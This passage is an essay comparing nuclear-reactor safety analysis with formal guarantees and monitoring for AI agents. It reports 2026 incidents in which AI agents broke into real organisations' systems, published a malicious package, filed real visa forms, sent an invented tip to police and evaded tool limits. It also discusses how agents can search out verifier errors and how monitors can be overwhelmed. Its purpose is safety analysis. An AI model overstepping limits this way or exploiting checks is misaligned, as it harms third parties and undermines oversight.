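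The dynamics can reduce the problem or make it worse. If steering removes a tenth of the error in each step, the bound never exceeds 10 cm, however long the robot drives. If the error grows by a tenth in each step, the bound is 11.6 m after 50 steps. Guarantees over many steps therefore depend on good feedback control.

Computers can't store arbitrary shapes, so analysts enclose each reachable set in a simple shape such as an upright box, which adds further width. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box about 1.41 times as wide. If the system turns the set by 45 degrees in every step and the analyst draws a new box each time, after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the real set, which has not grown.

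A similar problem arises when the analyst has only samples of the system's behaviour and a limit on how sharply its response can change. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that overapproximation based on such a limit may enlarge the reachable sets to include transitions that never occurred in the data. Including these transitions is safe, but it may lead the verifier to reject a controller that works well.

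### Probabilities that lie in a set

Reachability analysis treats all possible disturbances equally, so it is of little use when a disaster is possible but extremely unlikely. A Markov decision process instead consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state after each action. Ordinary versions require exact probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes robust versions, which require only that the probabilities lie in a known set. In an interval Markov decision process, the set gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability.

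Let V(t, s) be the worst-case probability of harm within t steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself harmful, and otherwise V(0, s) is 0. For longer periods, the formula is

V(t+1, s) = min over actions a [ max over p in 𝒫(s, a) [ Σ p(s′) V(t, s′) ] ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted probability distributions after action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The controller picks the action that minimises the danger, while an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities that maximise it.

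For interval models the opponent's choice is simple to calculate. In this invented example, a robot moves forward and may end up in one of three states:

| Next state | Later probability of harm | Permitted interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 1% | 70 to 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Close to an obstacle | 20% | 5 to 25% | 25% | 10% |
| Collision | 100% | 0 to 5% | 5% | 0% |
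| Total probability of harm | | | 10.7% | 2.9% |

The opponent first assigns the collision as much probability as the interval allows, then does the same for the next most dangerous state, and assigns the rest to the clear path.

Bounds of this kind also become loose over many steps, because the opponent chooses the probabilities separately in each state, even when a single fact determines all of them. Suppose a drone has to pass two corners. In a north wind it has a 10% chance of crashing at the first corner and none at the second, and in a south wind the reverse. If the wind is steady, the true risk is 10% whichever way it blows. But with an interval of 0 to 10% at each corner, the formula gives 19%, because the opponent can change the wind between the corners.

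Limited data widen the intervals further. Accurate models are often unavailable, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out, so researchers increasingly estimate them from samples. If engineers record 1,000 moves from one kind of state without a crash, the probability of a crash could still be as high as 0.3% per move at 95% confidence, or up to 26% over 100 moves. If the model has 10,000 such intervals and all of them must hold together at 95% confidence, each must allow for a crash probability of up to 1.2% per move, which raises the bound for 100 moves to 70%.

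Interval models are an attempt to tighten the bounds. Simplifying a continuous system to a finite number of states introduces error. If the model uses exact probabilities, analysts typically calculate this error separately and add it to the result, which *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes as a source of conservative guarantees. Interval models instead include the error in the probability ranges of the transitions it affects. The paper proposes a more general kind of model to tighten the bounds further, and notes that methods that avoid a finite model altogether are more conservative and often cover only a limited number of steps.

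### Estimating which environment is the real one

The estimating family uses data to judge how plausible each model of the environment is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability for any observation and for harm after any action. Bayes' rule updates each theory's plausibility as data come in. The agent must not act if the risk of harm is too high, but the true risk is unknown because nobody knows which theory is true.

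Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a committee of wise people, exactly one of whom has the correct theory. Averaging their opinions can go badly wrong if the person who is right is in the minority. Listening to the most worried member would always be safe, but some members' theories fit the evidence poorly. Bengio and colleagues' solution is to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

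For independent observations from an unchanging source, one method multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of harm it predicts and picks the theory with the highest product. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is almost surely no higher than the one this theory predicts. The proof shows that some sufficient number of observations exists, but not how to tell when the agent has reached it.

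A second result drops the assumption of independence and holds from the first observation. The procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the theories by their current weight.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

Suppose four theories have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 20% and 60%. The weighted average is 3%. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps the first three theories and gives a bound of 20%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four and gives 60%. With α = 0.1, it keeps the first two and gives 0.5%.

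The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm never exceeds the bound. It requires α to be smaller than δ times the weight the true theory had before any data came in. With 1,024 theories that were equally likely at the start and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000, so the agent must take a great many unlikely theories seriously.

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten slot machines. Payouts depended on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones, and a payout above a threshold made the machine explode, ending the game. Each game lasted up to 25 rounds, and they averaged the results over 10,000 games. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated risk was too high.

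With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent often died. For values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the simple average over all theories. Larger values of α usually led it to underestimate the risk of the most dangerous actions. The guarantee therefore held in the game, but the agent could do very little in the range where the guarantee applied.

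The risk threshold for a single action also has to account for repeated actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% risk in total.

The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a weight above zero. If it is missing, the weights tend to concentrate on the theories that fit the data best, and those theories may underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues name other open problems, including how to compute the weights for realistic theories and how to correct for errors in the neural networks that would approximate them. An agent might learn to exploit such errors.

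### The same 59 samples

Another kind of estimate uses samples instead of theories. The scenario approach, which control engineers have developed since the mid-2000s, is the most similar to the method used in reactor licensing. In its basic form, described in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026), the engineer collects N independent observations of whatever is uncertain, called scenarios, and chooses a design that handles them. The engineer can then bound the probability that the design will fail in a new scenario from the same source, without knowing the probability distribution.

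*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) gives the standard form. The engineer minimises a cost over the design variables θ, subject to one constraint for each scenario q:

minimise cᵀθ subject to f(θ, qᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

The function f must be convex in θ, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

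Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved the central result in 2008. If the design has d variables, the probability that its risk of failure exceeds ε is at most

Σ from i = 0 to d − 1 of (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The number of variables matters because, in a convex problem with d variables, at most d scenarios determine the solution. Removing the others from the sample would not change it.

Setting a temperature limit for a reactor is the simplest case. The engineer looks for the smallest T that is at least as high as every calculated peak temperature, so the design has one variable and the solution is the highest result in the sample. With d = 1 the formula reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, the expression behind Wilks' formula. For ε = 5% and 95% confidence it gives the familiar 59. Separate upper limits for temperature, oxidation and hydrogen add more variables:

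| Design variables | Scenarios needed | Equivalent in reactor licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | One limit, from the highest result |
| 2 | 93 | Joint limits for two outputs |
| 3 | 124 | Joint limits for three outputs |

These are the sample sizes that Wald's method requires. The second column also matches reactor analysts' practice of discarding the highest results. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes the same trade-off in control engineering, where discarding some constraints requires more scenarios but improves the design's objective value.

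Newer versions of the theory apply to many nonconvex problems. The engineer counts afterwards how many scenarios determined the design, and the bound depends on that count. This more general bound is looser, so if one of 59 scenarios turns out to determine the design, the general formula that Carè and colleagues use gives a risk of at most about 11% at 95% confidence, compared with 5% when the engineer knows in advance that only one scenario can determine it.

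Scenarios can be real-world measurements, such as recorded wind gusts or braking tests, whereas the reactor analyst's samples are code runs. Measurements avoid errors in a code, but they still have to come from the conditions the system will face later.

### A robot that has to stop

A delivery robot illustrates how the two families differ. It drives at 5 m/s and takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle, during which it covers 1.0 m. Friction then slows it down. With a friction coefficient μ and gravity of 9.81 m/s², the total stopping distance in metres is

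d = 1.0 + 25 / (2 × μ × 9.81)

The engineers know the formula but are unsure of μ, which depends on the floor. They could make three claims:

| Claim | Assumption about friction | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal estimate | 0.7 | 2.8 m |
| Estimate with uncertainty: 95% of stops are this short or shorter | Evenly spread between 0.5 and 0.9 | 3.5 m |
| Bound: every stop is this short or shorter | Never below 0.3 | 5.2 m |

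The 95% figure uses a friction coefficient of 0.52, because 5% of the assumed values are lower. In daily use, the bound requires the robot to keep 1.7 m more space clear in front of it.

On a wet floor with friction 0.4, the robot needs 4.2 m to stop. This exceeds the 95% distance but stays within the bound, which was large enough to cover a condition the engineers had not measured.

On ice with a friction of 0.1, the robot needs 13.7 m to stop, and both claims fail. The calculations are still correct, but their premises are false. The bound depended on friction never falling below 0.3, and the 95% figure came from a distribution that gave ice a probability of zero. A verifier that checked the proof against the environment model would have found no error.

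The claims fail in different ways if ice is rare. Suppose 1% of stops happen on ice and the rest match the assumed distribution. About 94% of all stops are then within 3.5 m, so the 95% claim is only slightly wrong. The claim that every stop is within 5.2 m is wrong for one stop in a hundred. But the 95% claim doesn't limit how long the remaining stops can be, and on ice the robot slides about 10 m past the stated distance.

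Sampling does not reveal the problem, because no simulated stop with friction between 0.5 and 0.9 can be longer than 3.55 m. Braking tests on real floors would help only if some of the floors were icy.

A Bayesian guardrail could do better if ice were among its theories. Suppose it starts with weights of 90% for a dry floor, 9% for a wet one and 1% for ice. With α = 0.005 it keeps the icy theory and requires 13.7 m of clear space before the robot can drive at 5 m/s. With α = 0.05 it excludes the icy theory from the start. After many normal stops the weight of the icy theory falls towards zero, and the guardrail allows the robot to drive at that speed with less clear space. The robot might then not have room to stop on a single icy patch, unless the guardrail also had a theory of mostly dry floors with occasional ice, which predicts nearly the same data as the dry theory until the first patch.

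The engineers could also lower the assumed minimum friction to 0.1. The bound would then hold on ice, but the robot would have to keep 13.7 m clear everywhere or drive more slowly. To stop within 3.5 m on ice, it could go no faster than about 2.4 m/s, roughly half its normal speed.

The monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would let the robot slow down only when necessary. If the monitor relied on wheel slip during braking, it would detect ice too late, because the robot would already be sliding at 5 m/s. It would need an earlier sign, such as a temperature near freezing, and somebody has to think of ice before choosing that sign.

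## Bounding or best estimate for AI: what carries over from reactors

Conservative bounding and best estimate plus uncertainty both relied on features of reactor accidents that other problems may lack. Anyone who uses either strategy for AI has to check which of these features the AI system shares. AI systems differ so much in this respect that the table separates a delivery robot, which does one job in a place its owner knows, from a general agent, an AI model that browses the web, runs programs and fills in forms.

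| Condition | Pipe break in a reactor | Delivery robot | General agent on the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding: the dangerous direction of each assumption is known | Mostly | Yes for friction and delay, no for people | Rarely |
| Bounding: pessimistic assumptions stay pessimistic together | Mostly | Yes for friction and delay | Not if people are part of the safeguard |
| Best estimate: experts can list what matters | Nearly | Nearly, on a known site | No |
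| Best estimate: tests exist at several scales | Yes, up to a full-size vessel | Yes, up to full size | Yes, but no theory connects them |
| Best estimate: the accident is fixed in advance | Yes | Partly | No |
| Both: the system does not choose its behaviour by the model | Yes | Depends on how it plans | No |

### Where the dangerous direction is known

The robot from the stopping-distance example comes close to the ideal case for bounding. At speed v, with a reaction delay t and a friction coefficient μ, its stopping distance in metres is

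d = v × t + v² / (2 × μ × 9.81)

More delay or less friction always makes the stopping distance d longer. Engineers know this without measuring anything, much as the experts of 1973 knew that leaving out the droplets raised the cladding temperature. The two contributions add up, so a pessimistic delay can't cancel out pessimistic friction. With a delay of at most 0.5 seconds and friction of at least 0.3, a robot moving at 5 m/s stops within 6.7 m. Engineers then only have to argue about whether those two limits are right.

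Even here, low friction is pessimistic only for stopping. Suppose the robot is tall, and its centre of gravity is twice as far above the floor as it is behind the front wheels. It tips forward if it brakes at more than half the acceleration of gravity, which it can do only where friction exceeds 0.5. An engineer who checks for tipping therefore has to assume a floor with good grip. Pressure in the reactor building posed the same problem, because low pressure is pessimistic for the core and high pressure for the walls. In both cases, the solution is to do a separate calculation for each danger.

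### People who react to the system

Bounding is much harder when people adapt to the system. Suppose a self-driving car can follow the car ahead at a short or a long distance. At the short distance, two other drivers cut in per hour, each time with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. At the long distance, the chance is only 1 in 400,000, but twelve drivers cut in per hour because the gap is larger. The more cautious distance is therefore four times safer per encounter but 50% more dangerous per hour. An engineer who tested only individual encounters would wrongly conclude that the long distance was safer overall.

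Pessimistic choices can also undermine each other when one of the safeguards is a person. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, and a monitor passes suspicious ones to a reviewer who has time for 50. A strict monitor flags 1,000 actions, including 99% of the harmful ones, but the reviewer can read only one flagged action in twenty and so sees about 5% of the harmful ones. A laxer monitor flags 50 actions, including 80% of the harmful ones, and the reviewer reads all 50. The stricter setting is safer only if flagged actions are held until someone has read them, and then the backlog grows by 950 actions a day.

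The conservative sets of human behaviour that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would solve this, because they already include people's reactions, but they would reduce performance. Suppose the robot must always be able to stop before it touches a person who may start walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. The floor has a friction coefficient of 0.3, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to start braking. If people are 1 m away, it can drive at about 0.9 m/s, slower than they walk. If they are 30 cm away, it must stay almost still.

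A bound over everything people might do is acceptable for a robot in a warehouse. For an agent that writes messages, such a bound would forbid every message, because people might do almost anything after reading one.

### What a realistic estimate needs

A realistic estimate needs a list of the processes that matter. The reactor experts' lists were never quite complete, and for decades they omitted fuel escaping from burst tubes. But the conservation laws limited how wrong an omission could make the estimate. Water and heat have to go somewhere, and a fuel rod can release only the energy it contains. No comparable law restricts what a website may do when an agent presses a button, and the people who build websites can change what the button does overnight.

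AI developers can test at several scales, at least superficially, by putting an agent in a simulated network, then on a copy of a website, then on the real one. But they lack anything like the ratios engineers use to compare a small test facility with a reactor. An engineer can calculate that steam in a narrow model of the downcomer moves sideways at 0.22 of its proper speed, and so predict the direction of the model's error. There is no accepted way to calculate how an agent's behaviour on a mock website differs from its behaviour on a live one.

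An agent may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested, or wrongly thinks so.

The CSAU analysts began by specifying one pipe break in one plant, and their uncertainty figure applied only to that case. A developer can specify the scenario in the same way for a robot that has to stop for an obstacle. A general agent decides for itself what to try next, often in response to what has just failed, so the developer can't specify the sequence of events beforehand. Developers can freeze one version of a model and test only that, as the analysts did with their code. But developers replace their models often, and an error rate measured on the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

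### Agents that find the model's errors

Model exploitation happens when an agent uses a model to choose its actions and ends up preferring the actions that the model gets wrong. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent picks whichever option looks best, and an option may look best only because the model misjudged it.

The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose a model's predictions of some temperature have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 150°F. For one course of action chosen in advance, the prediction is as likely to be too high as too low. If a planner instead compares ten courses of action that would all reach the same temperature and picks the one with the lowest prediction, that prediction will be about 230°F too low on average. With 1,000 options, it will be about 490°F too low. The model is equally accurate in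 every case, with an average error of zero over all the options.

Gaps in the model matter even more. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. A tester who submits 59 dangerous plans at random has a 0.6% chance of finding one that passes. An agent that tries 100,000 such plans is practically certain to find one. Whether it then carries out the plan depends on whether a safe plan would achieve its goal equally well.

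Nothing in a reactor searches for errors in the code. Steam takes the same path around the downcomer whatever TRAC predicts, so mistakes in TRAC have no effect on which accident occurs. The nuclear industry does have a slower version of this search. Over years, owners raised power until the calculated temperatures approached the limit, and some of those calculations contained the conductivity error. As a result, some of the plants with the least real margin were those whose owners had made the most use of the code. However, regulators could examine each step.

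Licensing statistics suggest a partial remedy. An owner may not keep drawing new samples until the plant passes, and similarly an agent should not be able to keep submitting plans until the verifier approves one. If the agent may submit 100 plans, and the chance of wrongly approving any of them must stay within 5%, each check must have an error rate of at most 0.05%. This correction covers only the submissions that are counted. An agent with its own copy of the model can test many plans in private and submit only the best one, like an analyst who tries many random seeds before choosing one.

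### Wrong assumptions in the tests of 2026

Incidents at the AI company Anthropic in 2026 show how an agent's search can find errors in the assumptions behind a safety case. The safety of each test depended on a description of the environment that was wrong somewhere, and the agent reached the error while trying to finish its task. The incidents were not controlled experiments on model exploitation, and the agents were not optimising against a simulator.

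Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns tests in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, which was acceptable only if the test machines were isolated. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the tests.

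In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In four, it had trouble reaching its fictional target company, found a real one with the same name online, extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In another, it could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. In the sixth, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

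Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 59 runs, the number that gives a 95/95 statement, would have had about a 0.25% chance of including one of the six. The statement would have been correct, since far more than 95% of the runs were harmless, but it would not have revealed the problem.

The agents differed in how they treated evidence that their assumption was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the machines' calendars showed the year 2026. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three isolated cases.

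Anthropic's first review also missed a set of transcripts, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, in that set. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

The rate in one environment was a poor guide to the rate in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar break-in exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. The two figures count somewhat different things, and most of the 141,006 runs probably never offered an opening,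 so a developer who had measured only the lower rate would have had no basis for predicting the higher one.

The incidents Anthropic reported on 9 October were milder, and the wrong assumptions were more ordinary. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that models took on real websites and servers: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a fee or an access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

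In one test, Claude was instructed to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page that did not exist. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes this explanation from the October report. The instruction was clear and the agent apparently tried to follow it, but it needed a correct model of the page to identify "the final step".

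In another test, the model had to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, or the model had closed it, the model filed visa applications on the State Department's live website (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). It filed 20, all incomplete, and the department processed none.

The case that attracted the most attention was partly a failure of the specification. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through tasks on randomly chosen websites, with instructions not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". One site collected tips about unsolved murders for the Philadelphia police, and Claude submitted a sighting it had invented. The rules didn't forbid submitting forms, and whoever wrote them probably hadn't considered that a plausible false statement on a form could mislead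 a murder investigation. The tip went to a spam folder. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, which seems right for the cases it described. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody outside the company can turn the report into an estimate with an uncertainty. The harm in Philadelphia was small because of the police department's spam filter, which was not part of the test's design.

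Anthropic responded with a bound. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Blocking form submissions would have been a weaker bound, because some pages send data while the user is still typing, and merely opening a link can change something on a badly built site. Cutting the connection covers these routes and any that nobody has thought of, but the July incidents show that somebody still has to check that the connection really is cut.

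### Critics of environment models

The general argument against such guarantees predates these incidents. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the world, so they can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of it. The paper's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail through its own bugs, but this proved nothing about whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

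He adds four practical difficulties. The most serious AI threats involve people and their bodies, which are too complex to model. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. AI will not help much with modelling until it far exceeds human experts, which will be too late. And a proof about a machine is useful only if the actual machine is the one the proof describes, which takes continual physical inspection to establish.

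Dickson supports the point about complexity with a 2022 simulation in which researchers modelled one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has some 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much simulated cell time, and human cells are more complicated. Faster computers and better AI are unlikely to have closed much of that gap since then. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection about proving DNA sequences harmless. The speaker has trouble describing how far beyond present biology he thinks such a proof is.

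One of several answers from proponents is that they are proposing something narrower. A reader replied to Dickson that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This is a good reply for known pathogens, because the machine only has to compare sequences. It does not cover a new virus that is on no list, and Dickson could fairly say that people worry about this case most.

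Another answer is to replace the accurate model with a conservative set. A synthesiser could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list, which requires no theory of how viruses harm people. It would also refuse most orders for legitimate research. Under Appendix K, plant owners similarly had to give up some power because droplet behaviour was poorly understood. Whether the restriction is acceptable depends on the use. A hospital that orders the same few sequences every week would hardly notice it, but a university laboratory could not work.

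Dalrymple and colleagues' third line of defence is to watch for the model's failures and fall back to something safe. Anthropic has built a version of this for its tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task is an easy fallback because stopping a test does no harm. A safe fallback would be harder to find for an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's computer network.

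Evidence that such a monitor works is also hard to get. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case described in the October report. If there had been 20 such cases, drawn at random, the formula behind the 59 runs would give 95% confidence that the tools block at least 86% of similar attempts. But known cases are not a random sample of future ones, and the developers had seen them. The PREMIUM teams faced a stricter test, because they had to predict results they had not seen.

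Some proponents of guarantees accept most of Dickson's points but disagree with his conclusion. They expect AI to produce attackers so capable that tests against known attacks will be of little use, and they see no alternative to proof. This is an argument that guarantees are needed, and it leaves open whether they are possible.

The reactor record weakens one part of Dickson's case. He distinguishes guarantees, which he thinks are unattainable for physical systems, from estimates, which he says people usually derive from past results and not from models. Regulators have no past results for a large pipe break, yet they have based licences on calculations of one since the early 1970s. Nobody calls those calculations proofs, but they are useful because regulators combine them with a limit, a margin and inspections. Inspection is routine in the nuclear industry, so Dickson's point about checking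 the actual machine describes a burden that an AI regulator could impose on a robot maker. His point is a stronger objection for an agent that runs on a company's distant servers.

The 2026 tests give both sides evidence they did not have in 2024. "The machine has no internet access" is about as simple as an environment model can be, yet it was false for months in tests run by a company that specialises in AI safety. Critics can fairly say that larger models will contain many statements like this one. Proponents can answer that this one was unusually easy to check, because a single test connection at the start of each run would have exposed the error.

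### Proof gets cheaper, the model does not

Dickson conceded in 2024 that AI would probably help with theorem proving, and it has helped enormously. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

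Checking that a robot's controller is safe in a given environment model is much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. But the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence that refers only to mathematical objects with exact definitions, whereas a theorem about a robot has to refer to physical things such as a floor. If the model's definition of the floor leaves out ice, a computer will still accept the proof. A longer or cleverer proof would not fix the omission, just as more samples could not correct a wrong input range in CSAU.

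Making proofs easier to produce is still valuable because it lets people check a system against many models. Verifying a controller against one careful model and 500 unfavorable variations of it used to be too much work. Developers could now routinely find how slippery the floor has to be, or how slow the sensors, before the proof fails. A reviewer can compare those limits of the guarantee with experience.

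If a proof takes minutes, a developer whose system fails under one environment model may also be tempted to adjust the model until the proof succeeds. The remedy is to settle the model, and who may change it, before anybody runs the verifier, just as regulators require sampling decisions to be settled in advance.

### Mixed designs

Nuclear analysts often mix the two strategies according to how much data they have, and AI developers could also mix them according to how bad the outcome would be. The delivery robot could keep its 95% distance of 3.5 m clear in front of parked pallets and its bound of 5.2 m clear in front of people. The shorter distance makes the robot faster, which is worth an occasional bumped pallet.

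For a general agent, the most reliable bounds are those that hold whatever the agent does. Suppose a bank lets an agent spend at most $100 a day from a separate account. Nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour, because the loss can't exceed $36,500 a year even if the agent is careless, misled by a website or searching for loopholes. The guarantee still rests on a model, but of the bank's software rather than the whole internet. Within the limit, developers can use realistic testing to estimate how often the agent buys the wrong thing.

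Chip designers already work in a similar way. They formally verify smaller parts of a design and test the whole with large numbers of randomised simulations, because formally verifying a complete chip is usually infeasible.

A second environment model, built by people who have not seen the first, would make exploitation harder. If each model wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000, and their mistakes are independent, only one in 100 million gets past both. The agent that searches 100,000 plans would then have a 0.1% chance of finding one. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because the two teams would have read the same literature and left out some of the same things. The BEMUSE teams' results differed widely, but their codes had omissions in common.

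The conductivity episode is a good argument for reserving some margin that nobody may assign to a known effect. The NRC could have required the 95/95 temperature to stay 300°F below the legal limit, which would have covered the largest correction that owners later reported. Writing the reserve down would also have prevented the NRC from relying on the same hidden conservatism for several purposes, since each newly discovered effect would have visibly reduced the reserve. The reserve would have restricted reactor power, and owners would have objected to it for that reason.

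Sizing the reserve is much harder for an AI system, because the 300°F comes from decades of corrections and AI developers have no comparable record. The reserve must also grow with the amount of searching the agent does. In the example with 1,000 options, choosing the one with the lowest prediction was enough alone to produce an average error of 490°F, which is more than the whole reserve.

The record will exist only if someone is required to keep it. Reactor owners must report significant errors in the evaluation model, even if no pipe has broken. After the October cases, the White House demanded incident reports and corrective action from AI companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). Cross quotes the demand as "not optional". The demand covers what agents have done without authorisation, so it applies only after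 something has gone wrong.

A closer equivalent would require an operator to report whenever the environment differed from the model by more than a stated amount, even if no harm resulted. A missing confirmation step would count, as would a practice form that failed to load. Novaknown, citing another outlet, dates one of the 20 visa applications to May and the other 19 to August. If the operator had been required to examine the first, the rest might not have happened. The weakness of such a rule is that it could produce too many reports, because the web constantly differs from any model of it. The operator would need thresholds, as the nuclear rule has, and would have little experience to guide the choice.

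The NRC's proposal of July 2026 divides the work the opposite way. It would relax the analysis of the rarest pipe breaks and keep it strict for the more likely ones. That can be reasonable for pipes, since relaxing the analysis does not in itself make a pipe more likely to break. It could do so indirectly, for instance if owners then run the reactor at higher power, so the proposal requires them to check the break frequency again after such changes.

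We have no such assurance with an agent. Suppose a developer leaves some route to harm out of the strict analysis because agents have taken it only once in 100,000 tasks. Those agents had easier routes to the goal. If those routes are then closed, or a new version of the agent is better at searching, the omitted route may become the usual one.

The NRC's reasoning could still apply to rare events that the agent cannot influence, such as an earthquake at the data centre or a power cut that stops a robot's brakes from getting a signal. For these, a developer might reasonably use a frequency estimate and a nominal calculation, if the frequency comes from records and not from the developer's own model. A low past frequency is not a good reason to relax the analysis of anything the agent can cause.
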